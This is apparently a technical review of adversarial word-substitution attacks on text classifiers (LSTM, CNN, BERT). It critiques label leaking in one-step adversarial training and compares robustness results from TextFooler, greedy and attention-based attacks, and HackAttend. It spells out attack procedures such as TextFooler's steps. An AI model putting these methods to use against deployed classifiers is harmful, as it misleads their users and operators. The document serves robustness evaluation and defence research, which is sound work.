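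The results differ when measured by the share of texts for which the attack changed the model's answer. On hotel reviews, this share was 50% for the convolutional network and 51% for both the LSTM and BERT. On the posts, it was 30% for the convolutional network, 25% for the LSTM and 26% for BERT. By this measure, BERT was about as vulnerable as the LSTM. Alshahrani and colleagues tried adversarial training only on BERT, where it recovered 2.6 points of the average prediction score on hotel reviews and 2.1 on the posts.

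## Why attacked reviews scored higher than clean ones

After training on attacked reviews with weight perturbation, the Arabic LSTM classified 88.6% of the attacked test reviews correctly but only 73.2% of the clean ones. Of the 21 models that Radman and Duwairi trained adversarially, 17 did better on attacked reviews than on clean ones. The attack lowered the LSTM's average loss on the test reviews from 0.730 to 0.299, when an attack should raise it.

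The 15.4-point gap amounts to about 447 of the 2,902 reviews. The LSTM misclassified about 778 clean reviews, so the attack must have corrected more than half of those errors.

### Why 88.6% cannot be robust accuracy

When the attacker may leave the text unchanged, as in the threat model of Jia and colleagues, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The LSTM already misclassifies 26.8% of the clean reviews, and such an attacker can leave those alone, so its robust accuracy is at most 73.2%.

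A stricter score would count a review only if the model classifies both the original and the attacked version correctly. The LSTM misclassifies 26.8% of the originals and 11.4% of the attacked versions. Its stricter score would be 61.8% if it never fails on both versions of the same review, and 73.2% if the errors overlap as much as possible. For the LSTM-CNN, the range is 56.3% to 76.1%. The LSTM's range lies within the LSTM-CNN's, so the published scores don't show which model is more robust, even against an attacker who can choose only between these two versions.

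Robust accuracy could in principle exceed clean accuracy if the attacker had to replace every word. One could define such a threat model here because the Arabic neighbour lists leave out the original word. But no real attacker would follow that rule, and this attack tries only one of the ten billion versions of a ten-word review that the rule would permit.

The published algorithm shows how an attack can end up helping the model. It computes a single gradient, which describes the loss only near the original embeddings, and then takes a step as long as the embeddings. By comparison, a mid-grey photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows a change of at most 1.74, or about 6% of that length. The attack also replaces every word, even where this helps the model. It computes the gradient from the true label, so the choice of substitute depends on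 the answer the model is supposed to predict.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same pattern in images. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs altered with FGSM, which uses the true label. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on the size of the change. They trained another network with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. This attack doesn't use the true label, and the network trained with it scored 77.3% on clean images and at most 73.4% on attacked ones.

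They called the effect label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies it when the attack doesn't use that label. They attributed this to one-step attacks making a simple, predictable change that the model can learn to recognise. They considered an attack defective if it left accuracy higher than on clean images. The effect was strongest with FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient, but they also saw a weaker effect with other one-step attacks that use the true label. The Arabic attack is also a one-step attack that uses the true label.

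A logistic classifier, the simplest model for two classes, shows where the information comes from. It computes the probability of a positive review as p = σ(w·x + b), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for positive reviews and y = 0 for negative ones, the usual loss and its gradient with respect to the input are:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

∇ₓL = (p − y) w

Since p lies between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is negative for every positive review and positive for every negative one. Scaling the gradient to the length of x removes the size of this factor but keeps its sign:

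shift = −‖x‖ w/‖w‖ if y = 1, and +‖x‖ w/‖w‖ if y = 0

The shift can therefore point in only two directions, one for each label. A network with a curved response can use the direction to identify the label, but the logistic classifier cannot, because its slope is the same everywhere and the shift always makes the correct answer less likely.

### A word with two neighbours

Suppose that a review consists of the single word "book", and that half of all such reviews are positive. The embedding of "book" is (0, 2), and its two neighbours are "volume" at (−1, 2) and "novel" at (1, 2). The network looks only at the first number, a, and answers "positive" if this score is above zero:

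s(a) = a − 2a³

For "book" the score is 0, so the network can only guess on clean reviews and gets half of them right.

At a = 0 the score has a slope of +1, so for a positive review the loss rises as a falls. The attack shifts "book" by its own length, 2, to (−2, 2). This point has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to "volume" and 0.32 to "novel", so the attack substitutes "volume". "Volume" scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the network correctly classifies the review as positive. In a negative review the attack shifts "book" the other way and substitutes "novel", which scores −1, so the classification is again correct. The network's accuracy is 50% on clean reviews and 100% on attacked ones.

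An attacker who tried both neighbours of "book" would put "novel" in the positive reviews and "volume" in the negative ones, and the network would get every review wrong, so its robust accuracy is zero. The one-step attack misses these substitutions because the slope at "book" gives the wrong direction for a jump as long as the distance to either neighbour.

A longer review can contain many weak hints of this kind, because the attack replaces every word. If each of 40 substitutes independently pointed to the correct label 60% of the time, a majority vote among them would be correct about 90% of the time.

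### Do models learn this in practice?

The example shows only that such a network can exist, but He, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that image classifiers trained with one-step attacks learn something similar. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during one-step training, unlike the slower decline of robust overfitting. After the collapse, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 75.9% of clean images, 99.3% of images attacked with one-step FGSM and 0.1% of images attacked with multi-step PGD.

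To find out what the network was responding to, He and colleagues gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM change from that label and checked whether the network predicted it. Guessing would match the label 10% of the time. The network predicted the random label for up to about 40% of the images after training with changes limited to 8/255, and for more than 90% with a limit of 16/255, so convolutional networks can also detect traces of the label in the attack. They suggest that larger changes carry a stronger trace, which is a reason to suspect the very long step in the Arabic attack. When they removed one of the 64 channels in the network's first convolutional layer, accuracy under FGSM fell to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

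Lower loss after an attack is also a known warning sign of the collapse. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one-step attacks already lower the loss on a few training images before the collapse happens. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links the collapse to attacked versions of images that the network had already misclassified without an attack. In the Arabic experiment, the average test loss fell after the attack for 19 of the 21 adversarially trained models.

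The closest evidence for text comes from *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023), which aimed to alter people's posts so that a model trained on them would learn nothing useful. It used an LSTM's gradient, computed from the true label, to choose one word to replace in each text. In the most effective set of replacements, no substitute appeared under more than one label. Five words accounted for at least 91% of the replacements in each of four news categories, 60% in negative film reviews and 87% in positive ones. Models trained on the altered texts learned these words instead of the content and did badly on unaltered text.

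Li and colleagues chose words that lower the loss, while the Arabic attack is designed to raise it. In *TextCloak* (2026), the rule for loss-lowering replacements is to choose the word s that minimises (e(s) − e(w))·∇L, where e(s) and e(w) are the embeddings of the new and old words. The Arabic attack follows the gradient in the opposite direction, but its choices depend on the label just as much. A more important difference is that Li and colleagues' most effective replacements stayed fixed during training, while the Arabic attack recomputed its substitutes for every batch as the weights changed. That should make the traces harder to learn, although the image network learned them under the same conditions.

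Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, offer a rival explanation. They trained a 110-layer network with the least-likely-class attack, which does not use true labels. The network was still more accurate under FGSM (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%), although a multi-step attack with a quarter of the size limit reduced its accuracy to 9.2%. They found that a short way along the FGSM step, the gradient began to point slightly against the original one, so moving further lowered the loss. The toy network's score reverses in the same way. A model may therefore score higher under a one-step attack without having learned to recognise label traces during training. Under either explanation, a high score under attack is not evidence of robustness.

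### The authors' own explanations

Radman and Duwairi noticed that their models scored higher on attacked reviews than on clean ones and offered three hypotheses. One is that the attack changes only the inputs, whereas the true worst case would change the weights too, because the gradient depends on both. This seems mistaken, because an attacker who submits a review can't change the model's weights, and with the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to the input is correct for small changes.

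Replacing the shifted embedding with a listed word adds another approximation, as they also point out, and this probably weakens the attack a good deal. But a weak attack should leave accuracy near its clean level or a little below, so the approximation does not explain how the attack corrected at least 447 errors.

Their remaining hypothesis is that the attacked test reviews resemble the attacked training reviews, and that the models overfit to them. They left this for later research because the training attacks change with the weights and are hard to track. Overfitting could explain why the LSTM's clean accuracy was only 73.2% after training without clean reviews, compared with 82.4% after ordinary training. It explains less well why the LSTM scored 88.6% on attacked reviews, which is 6.2 points higher than any model in the study scored on clean test reviews. If the attack did not use the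 label, it would compute the attacked text from only the clean text and the model, so the attacked text could not contain more information about the label than the clean text did. The attacked text might still be easier for a small model to classify, for example if the attack replaced rare words with common ones. Unfamiliarity with clean text also can't explain the result of mixed training, where the LSTM saw both kinds of review and still did 3.1 points better on the attacked ones.

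Label leaking is compatible with their overfitting hypothesis and makes it more specific, because it identifies what the models could have overfitted to. It fits the algorithm and the scores, but it remains an inference, since Radman and Duwairi did not test for it. Four fairly simple experiments would help to decide:

- **Use the predicted label.** Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the attack from the model's own answer. Nothing would change for the reviews that the LSTM already classifies correctly. For the others, the substitutes would now point to its wrong answer. If the LSTM takes the label from the substitutes, its score should fall from 88.6% to 73.2% or lower.
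- **Substitute at random.** Replacing each word with a random one of its ten neighbours produces text similar to the training text but without traces of the label. A score that stayed near 88.6% would favour familiarity with substitutes over label leaking.
- **Transfer the attack from another model.** The ordinarily trained LSTM could choose the substitutes for the adversarially trained one. When Na and colleagues did this with image networks, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 81.5% when the network faced its own one-step attack. Transferred substitutes still depend on the true label, so a high score would prove little, but a low one would show that the model's own attack is weak.
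- **Search in several steps.** The attacker could go through the review word by word, try the original and all ten neighbours, and keep whichever gives the highest loss. With two classes, the result cannot exceed clean accuracy. The difference can be very large: one of the networks of Kurakin and colleagues scored 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under the multi-step version with the same limit.

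Only the search would give a usable estimate of robustness. Using the predicted label is the easiest test to run, but it would not show whether the LSTM had learned to recognise the substitutes or whether its loss starts to fall along the step, as Na and colleagues describe.

### What this does to the ranking

The plain LSTM and GRU scored highest of the seven models on attacked reviews under all three adversarial regimes. When trained without clean reviews, they scored 12.2 to 16.7 points higher on attacked reviews than on clean ones, while the other five models scored 2.0 to 4.7 points higher. The two recurrent models had no advantage on clean text in these regimes, scoring 70.1 to 74.5 against 71.7 to 76.0 for the others. They may have done best on attacked reviews because they were better at detecting the traces that the attack left, and adding a convolution may have lowered their scores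 by making those traces harder to detect.

Accuracy on clean reviews and accuracy on attacked reviews are both upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower of each model's two scores is the tighter bound. With weight perturbation, this bound is 73.2 for the LSTM and 76.0 for the LSTM-CNN, which reverses their order on attacked reviews. The order also reverses for the GRU and its hybrid, and for both pairs after training on attacked reviews only. In mixed training, the recurrent models' lead over their hybrids shrinks from about four points to about one. Comparing upper bounds doesn't establish that the hybrids are more robust, but it removes the evidence that the plain recurrent models are.

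The scores after ordinary training don't have this problem, because those models weren't trained on attacked reviews and so couldn't learn the traces. With ordinary training, the convolution lowered scores on attacked reviews by 6.0 to 10.2 points in all three models it was added to. The evidence is limited to one weak attack, which may have worked better on some models than on others.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

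A different set of test reviews would have given slightly different scores. For a score of 0.80 on 2,902 reviews, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2902) ≈ 0.015

This is about 1.5 points in either direction. Kurakin and colleagues, who tested on 50,000 images, had margins of about 0.4 points.

Comparing two models on the same reviews is more precise, because only the reviews that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. If d is the share of such reviews, the margin for the difference is about 1.96 × √(d/2902). This gives 1.2 points if the models disagree on 10% of the reviews and 1.6 points if they disagree on 20%. Radman and Duwairi do not report how often their models disagreed, but even complete disagreement would give a margin of only 3.6 points.

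Sampling error cannot explain any of the eight drops in attacked score after adding a convolution to a recurrent model, since each was at least 4.0 points. It also cannot explain the attention model's drop of 8.8 points after ordinary training. The attention model's gains of 1.6 and 1.4 points under two of the adversarial regimes are doubtful, because they would fall within the margin of error if the models disagreed on slightly more than 20% of the reviews. Most of the differences on clean text after ordinary or mixed training are too small to interpret, and so is the difference between the LSTM (84.7) and the GRU (84.9) under attack after mixed training.

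These margins describe how a trained model would do on other reviews, but not how the scores would change if the model were retrained from different random starting weights and with the reviews in a different order. Na and colleagues noticed that the starting weights slightly affected their results, so they gave the networks they compared the same partly trained starting point. Radman and Duwairi report one score for each model and regime, with no repeated runs. Weight perturbation had opposite effects on the clean scores of the LSTM and the very similar GRU, which may be a sign that single runs vary by several points.

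If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The three drops after ordinary training would exceed that margin, but the drops of about four points in mixed training would not. With five runs of each model, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points. Repeating the runs would have taken little compute, because an ordinary run made only 390 weight updates to a small network.

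## Text models attacked after ordinary training

The attack on the Arabic classifiers took one step and never checked whether its substitutions affected the model's output. Stronger attacks check the output after each substitution and continue until it is wrong. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups used such attacks to compare kinds of layer after ordinary training, where label leaking is not a concern. Transformers were mostly more robust than LSTMs, and LSTMs slightly more robust than convolutional networks, but the transformers usually had far more pretraining.

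### LSTMs against self-attention

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) compared LSTMs with transformers on three tasks. For sentiment classification, they used Yelp reviews and three models: a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and a smaller BERT with three self-attention layers and no pretraining. The LSTM was a hybrid, with an attention layer between its recurrent layer and the classifier. Clean accuracy was 90.7% for the LSTM, 93.7% for BERT and 87.3% for the smaller BERT.

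They attacked 100 test reviews that all three models classified correctly, and each attack could replace only one word:

- The random attack replaces any word with any other. Its score is the average of 100,000 tries.
- The synonym attack goes through the review and tries listed synonyms for each word.
- The attention attacks pick the word with the highest or the lowest attention weight and try random words in its place.
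- The greedy attack blanks out each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the output, and then tries random words there.
- The constrained greedy attack prefers the substitute that moves the model's own representation of the sentence least.

The table gives each attack's success rate, which is the percentage of the 100 reviews for which it produced a wrong answer.

| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Small transformer, not pretrained |
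|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Constrained greedy | 78 | 50 | 53 |

The greedy attack succeeded 26 percentage points less often against the small transformer than against the LSTM. With 100 reviews, the margin of error for this difference is at most about 16 points, so the random choice of reviews does not explain it. The 12-point difference under the synonym attack is less certain, because its margin of error could be as large as 13 points if the two models failed on different reviews.

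Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the transformers were consistently harder to fool, but replacing the word with the lowest attention weight fooled the small transformer twice as often as the LSTM. Attacks that use attention weights to choose words are hard to compare across models, though. In the LSTM, the attention layer comes just before the classifier, so a highly weighted word directly influences the answer. In BERT, the attack used the first layer's weights, averaged over its 12 heads, and eleven more layers come between those weights and the classifier.

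The models ranked in the same order on the other two tasks. In textual entailment, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The greedy attack succeeded against the LSTM in 95% of cases and against BERT in 75%; with synonyms, the rates were 63% and 56%. The small transformer was too inaccurate on this task to include.

In translation, a six-layer transformer without BERT-style pretraining on unlabelled text was more robust than an LSTM. An attacker who could change up to three input words forced a chosen word into the LSTM's translation 27.5% of the time and into the transformer's 10.5% of the time. One typo per sentence lowered the LSTM's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 25.1 to 13.4, and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0. These results are evidence that self-attention improves robustness even without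 such pretraining. However, the transformer was a ready-made public model that already translated better, and its training data may have differed from the LSTM's.

### Does a changed word spread less through attention?

Since every position in a self-attention layer draws on every word, one might expect a single changed word to disturb everything. Hsieh and colleagues argue that the disturbance is usually small. They consider one layer with one head, in which the score between positions i and j is

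sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings, and W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices for queries and keys. Suppose an attacker changes the embedding at position m by Δ, whose length is at most δ. At every other position i, only the score for word m changes, by xᵢᵀz, where z = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ.

The theorem assumes that the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the average size of a coordinate is at most 1/√d. The same is true along any fixed direction, including that of z. The length of z is at most Cδ, where C is the product of the norms of W_Q and W_K (the most that each can stretch a vector). Therefore:

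E|change in score| ≤ Cδ/√d

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the change is at least ε is then at most Cδ/(ε√d). Most scores should therefore change very little when there are many dimensions.

The size of the bound depends on C. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, and two unrelated vectors on the unit sphere are about 1.41 apart. If C is 1, the average change in a score is at most 0.05, which would alter the word's weight by about 5% before softmax rescales the weights. If each matrix has a norm of 5, C is 25 and the bound rises to 1.28, enough to multiply the weight by 3.6. Hsieh and colleagues expect the regularisation used in training to keep the norms small, but they don't report the norms.

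The assumption of random directions is harder to defend. Training adjusts W_Q and W_K so that some words match others strongly, and an attacker chooses the substitute after reading the sentence. If 15 words have nearly orthogonal embeddings, as random vectors in 768 dimensions would be, a z of length 1 pointing towards their average changes all 15 scores by about 1/√15, or 0.26, while a random z of that length changes them by only about 0.04. The attacker needs a real word that produces such a z. There may be no such word, but the theorem does not rule it out.

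The theorem also leaves out the value vectors, so replacing word m can change every position's output even if the attention weights stay the same. The comparison with recurrence uses a different standard, because Hsieh and colleagues point out that a changed word alters every later state of a simple recurrent layer but do not estimate by how much. A change can also fade as it passes through a recurrent layer, as in an LSTM with a low forget gate.

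The paper reports how much the representations changed under the constrained greedy attack on sentiment. The average change was 83% of the representation's original length for the LSTM and 56% for BERT. This agrees with the argument, but BERT was pretrained and the attack chose different substitutes for each model. The same measurement on the small transformer would have been more informative, but the paper does not report it. Its plots for BERT show the change concentrated at a few positions after the first layer and gradually spreading to the whole sentence in later layers.

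Stable attention scores may also matter less for sentiment than for other tasks. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT's attention directly without changing the text. Their method, HackAttend, finds the layers and heads that matter most to an answer, then blocks the 1% of connections between positions in those heads that have the largest gradients. This made BERT wrong on 98.9% to 100% of the questions it had answered correctly in three tests of reading and reasoning, but on only 27.4% of the film reviews. The researchers suggest that a few keywords are often enough to judge sentiment.

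The near-total success on reasoning is less striking because blocking random connections also succeeded in 61.7% to 88.4% of cases. BERT's clean accuracy on these tests was only 39.6% to 64.7%, so many of its correct answers were probably marginal. An attacker who can only submit text can't block connections, and Liong and colleagues present the method as a way to study the model. They did not try a similar attack on a recurrent network.

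### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a paper published at a conference the following year, introduced TextFooler, which became one of the standard word substitution attacks. It needs only the model's output scores and works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the deletion lowers the score of the correct label. Skip words such as "the" and "when".
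2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from embeddings that push opposites apart. Keep those with the same part of speech that leave the whole sentence similar in meaning, as judged by a separate sentence-embedding model.
3. If any of these substitutes changes the model's answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most and move on to the next word.

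They attacked a convolutional network like Kim's, a one-layer bidirectional LSTM with 150 units, and BERT, using 1,000 test examples from each dataset. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the average share of words changed, all in percent.

| Dataset (average length) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film review sentences (20 words) | 78.0 / 2.8 / 14.3 | 80.7 / 3.1 / 14.9 | 86.0 / 11.5 / 16.7 |
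| IMDB, film reviews (215 words) | 89.2 / 0.0 / 3.5 | 89.8 / 0.3 / 5.1 | 90.9 / 13.6 / 6.1 |
| Yelp, business reviews (152 words) | 93.8 / 1.1 / 8.3 | 96.0 / 2.1 / 10.6 | 97.0 / 6.6 / 13.9 |
| AG News, news topics (43 words) | 91.5 / 1.5 / 15.2 | 91.3 / 3.8 / 18.6 | 94.2 / 12.5 / 22.0 |
| Fake news articles (885 words) | 96.7 / 15.9 / 11.0 | 94.0 / 16.4 / 10.1 | 97.8 / 19.3 / 11.7 |

BERT has the highest attacked accuracy on all five datasets, followed by the LSTM and then the CNN, but the gaps between the models are small compared with the accuracy they lost under attack. All three lost at least 74 points, while BERT's lead over the LSTM ranges from 2.9 to 13.3 points. The LSTM leads the CNN by at most 2.3 points, and on IMDB by 0.3 points, or three reviews out of 1,000.

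When attacked accuracy is this close to zero, the share of words changed is a better way to compare the models. On IMDB the attack changed about 8 words per review to fool the CNN, 11 for the LSTM and 13 for BERT. By this measure, too, the LSTM did better than the CNN on four datasets, but not on fake news.

On textual entailment, BERT kept its lead on MultiNLI but not on SNLI. On SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs based on image captions, its accuracy under attack was 4.0%, against 5.1% for ESIM, a model built from LSTMs. On the more varied MultiNLI, BERT scored 9.6% and ESIM 7.7%.

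The models also failed on different texts. Of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler altered to fool the LSTM, BERT still classified 87.9% correctly and the CNN 74.9%. Of those altered to fool BERT, the LSTM classified 85.1% correctly. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use would therefore do much less damage than the table suggests.

### What pretraining contributes

Jin and colleagues gave the CNN and the LSTM pretrained embeddings but trained the layers above them only on the task's training data. BERT came with all 12 of its layers pretrained. It also had 110 million weights, whereas the LSTM had roughly 420,000 outside its embedding table, if its 150 units are per direction. BERT's advantage in the table could come from self-attention, pretraining, size or a mixture. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) mentions an earlier conjecture that pretraining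 on some 3 billion tokens may explain BERT's robustness.

The small transformer of Hsieh and colleagues helps to separate these factors, although it differs from BERT in depth as well as in pretraining. The greedy attack, which may use any word, succeeded 53% of the time against the small transformer and 52% against BERT, so pretraining seems to have contributed nothing there. The synonym attack succeeded 27% of the time against the LSTM, 15% against the small transformer and 6% against BERT, so a little under half of BERT's advantage over the LSTM appeared only with pretraining and greater depth.

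Pretraining may explain this difference between the attacks. Synonyms appear in similar contexts across the billions of words used in pretraining, so a pretrained model may treat them alike, but this doesn't help when an attack changes "my visit" to "cello visit". TextFooler substitutes near-synonyms, so pretraining probably explains a good part of BERT's lead in that comparison.

Transformers with the same kind of layers can also differ considerably in robustness. *ProTransformer* (2024) attacked three pretrained models on AG News with TextFooler. BERT kept 19.7% accuracy, RoBERTa (which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining) 13.0%, and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) 13.2%. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, RoBERTa kept the most accuracy, 41.2%, and BERT was second with 37.5%. Results for the same architecture also vary between evaluations. BERT's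 19.7% under TextFooler is 7.2 points above the 12.5% that Jin and colleagues measured on the same dataset, a difference nearly as large as the 8.7 points they found between BERT and the LSTM.

More pretraining does not always make a model more robust, and the kind of pretraining may matter more than the amount. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of published models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Eight pairs with BERT's architecture became less robust, by 16.8% on average, while two Electra pairs became more robust. The paper attributes this to architecture, but Electra's layers are almost the same as BERT's. The main difference is in pretraining, where Electra learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, much as a substitution attack swaps words. Two Electra pairs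 are too few to establish whether architecture or pretraining explains the result.

### Swapping one layer in a reading comprehension model

Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a better controlled comparison of convolution and recurrence. Their models answered five-option multiple-choice questions about films from written plot summaries. Attention compared the question and each answer with the plot, first word by word and then sentence by sentence. A further layer, either convolutional (with widths of 1, 3 and 5) or an LSTM, condensed the results into a single list of numbers. Both versions had the same pretrained embeddings and overall structure, though the researchers tuned some training settings separately. They trained each version 11 times from different starting weights and averaged most results over the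 best nine.

Replacing common words in the questions with hand-picked synonyms lowered the accuracy of the combined models by less than one point. The 51 substitution rules changed a quarter of the questions. The researchers chose the synonyms without looking at the models' answers, so this was a much weaker test than TextFooler.

A more damaging attack added ten words of gibberish to the end of the plot. It started from common words and then changed them one at a time to reduce the model's confidence in the correct answer. The replacements came from common words alone, from common words and the question, or from these and the wrong answers. Because the attack was slow to compute, they ran it on 200 questions:

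| Added words from | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| Common words | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Common words and the question | 57.4 | 68.1 |
| Common words, the question and wrong answers | 13.6 | 23.2 |

The LSTM's lead over the CNN grew from 4.2 points without an attack to 10.7 and 9.6 points under the two stronger attacks. Blohm and colleagues took this as a sign that recurrent models rely less on matching patterns. Under the strongest attack, however, the CNN scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and the LSTM scored barely above it.

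The attacks also transferred between the two versions, unlike those in the TextFooler experiment. The LSTM scored 22.1% against gibberish optimised for the CNN, slightly below its 23.2% against gibberish optimised for the LSTM itself. The CNN scored 21.5% against the LSTM's gibberish. The attacks probably transferred because both versions relied on overlap between the answers and the plot, and the added words overlapped with wrong answers. A close synonym, by contrast, exploits something that one particular model has learned about one word.

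When Blohm and colleagues instead removed the plot sentence that received the most attention from the model, accuracy fell to 31.6% for the CNN and 32.6% for the LSTM, so the choice of layer made little difference once the evidence was gone. One of the researchers answered 11 of 20 such questions correctly, nine by using hints elsewhere in the plot and two by guessing.

Blohm and colleagues did not try to defend their models by adding attacked examples to the training data, because of a 2017 result by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on another question-answering dataset. In that study, training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts protected a model against distracting sentences at the end of a passage. When the attacker put the sentence at the beginning, the model failed almost as badly as one without this training. It had apparently learned to ignore the end of the text, which testing only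 with the attack used in training would not have revealed.

### Do the substitutes preserve the meaning?

All of these scores are valid only if the correct answer stays the same after the attack. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) dispute that it does in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler and three similar attacks on BERT and showed people 100 of each attack's substitutions in context. The raters scored how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that each substitution preserved the meaning of the passage. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13%, 7% and 3% for the other three attacks.

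Their best-known figure, that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning, refers to whole attacked texts and is an estimate. They count an attack as valid only if all of its substitutions are valid. With p as the share of valid substitutions and q(i) as the share of successful attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

Σᵢ q(i) pⁱ

At p = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over attacks of all lengths, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for the weakest attack. The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true.

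A substituted word can change a review's meaning without changing whether the review is favourable, which is all a sentiment classifier has to predict. Jin and colleagues asked people to label film review sentences altered in attacks on the LSTM, and these labels matched those of the originals 92% of the time. The 96% to 99% figure therefore overstates how many attacks are useless for testing a sentiment classifier, but it does show that TextFooler often does something other than replace words with synonyms.

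Stricter limits on changes to the text make attacks much less successful. The original TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so small changes can add up. Hauser and colleagues instead compared every version with the original text and required closer synonyms. With the strictest settings, the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 7.5% on AG News and from 90.5% to 11.1% on short Yelp reviews. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from about 14% to 87% on AG News and from about 9% to 87% on Yelp.

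They tested only BERT, so this work doesn't show how the CNN and the LSTM would rank under the stricter rules. Two pieces of evidence conflict. One comes from the results of Jin and colleagues, in which the texts that fooled BERT were the least similar to their originals and those that fooled the CNN were the most similar. On AG News, the average similarity was 0.57 for BERT, 0.63 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the CNN. A stricter limit would therefore probably rule out more of the successful attacks on BERT and increase its lead.

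Human ratings collected by Hsieh and colleagues suggest the opposite. People gave the original label to 68.8% of the reviews altered to fool BERT, but to only 52.1% of those altered to fool the LSTM, about what guessing would give. If these shares apply to all the successful attacks, counting only those that kept the original label lowers the constrained greedy attack's success rate from 50% to about 34% for BERT and from 78% to about 41% for the LSTM, and the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6. The attack measured similarity using each model's own representation of the sentence, so the limits on changes were looser in practice for the LSTM.

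### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons rarely include recurrent or convolutional networks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, tests only transformer encoders, the family that includes BERT. It excludes generative language models because two of them, with 3.8 and 8 billion weights, were less accurate than BERT on clean text in preliminary tests.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten transformers, including generative models, to detect hate speech and other biased text, then attacked them with TextFooler and a gradient-based method. The attacks' average success rates against the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families were all between 42% and 47%. It therefore seems to matter little whether each position attends to words on both sides, as in BERT and RoBERTa, or only to earlier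 words, as in GPT-2. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The highest success rate in the study, 67.7%, was against Gemma, which has 2 billion weights, on political bias. Training models on a related dataset first often made them easier to fool, and did so for RoBERTa in every sequence of datasets tried.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a recent study that still includes a recurrent model, agrees with the older ranking. It tested detectors of fraudulent text messages, including mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and a hybrid of a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM. Changes to message structure damaged mBERT more than any other attack did, but its degradation score was 0.32, compared with 0.72 for the hybrid. When the attacker switched some words into another language, mBERT scored 0.03 and the hybrid 0.27. The paper attributes mBERT's resistance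 to language switching to multilingual pretraining, which gives translations of a phrase similar representations. As in 2019, the comparison does not separate the effect of the transformer architecture from that of its pretraining.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) compares Mamba-2.8b, a state space model (a recent design built on a linear recurrence), with the transformer Pythia-2.8b under adversarial prompts. The two have the same number of weights, maximum text length and pretraining data, so a difference in robustness would be much easier to attribute to the layers. But Pythia's scores were already close to the bottom of the scale, so the paper added a stronger transformer, SmolLM3-3B, as a baseline, although its training does not match Mamba's.

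## Training with guarantees against word substitution

Attacks like TextFooler give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. In 2019, Jia and colleagues obtained a lower limit by training classifiers so that a calculation can prove, for individual reviews, that no combination of listed substitutes changes the answer.

A review has far too many versions to check one by one. Making the model treat neighbouring words as the same word would stop substitution from having any effect, but it would also make the model useless for sentiment, because chains of neighbours connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 of them ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

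### Interval bound propagation

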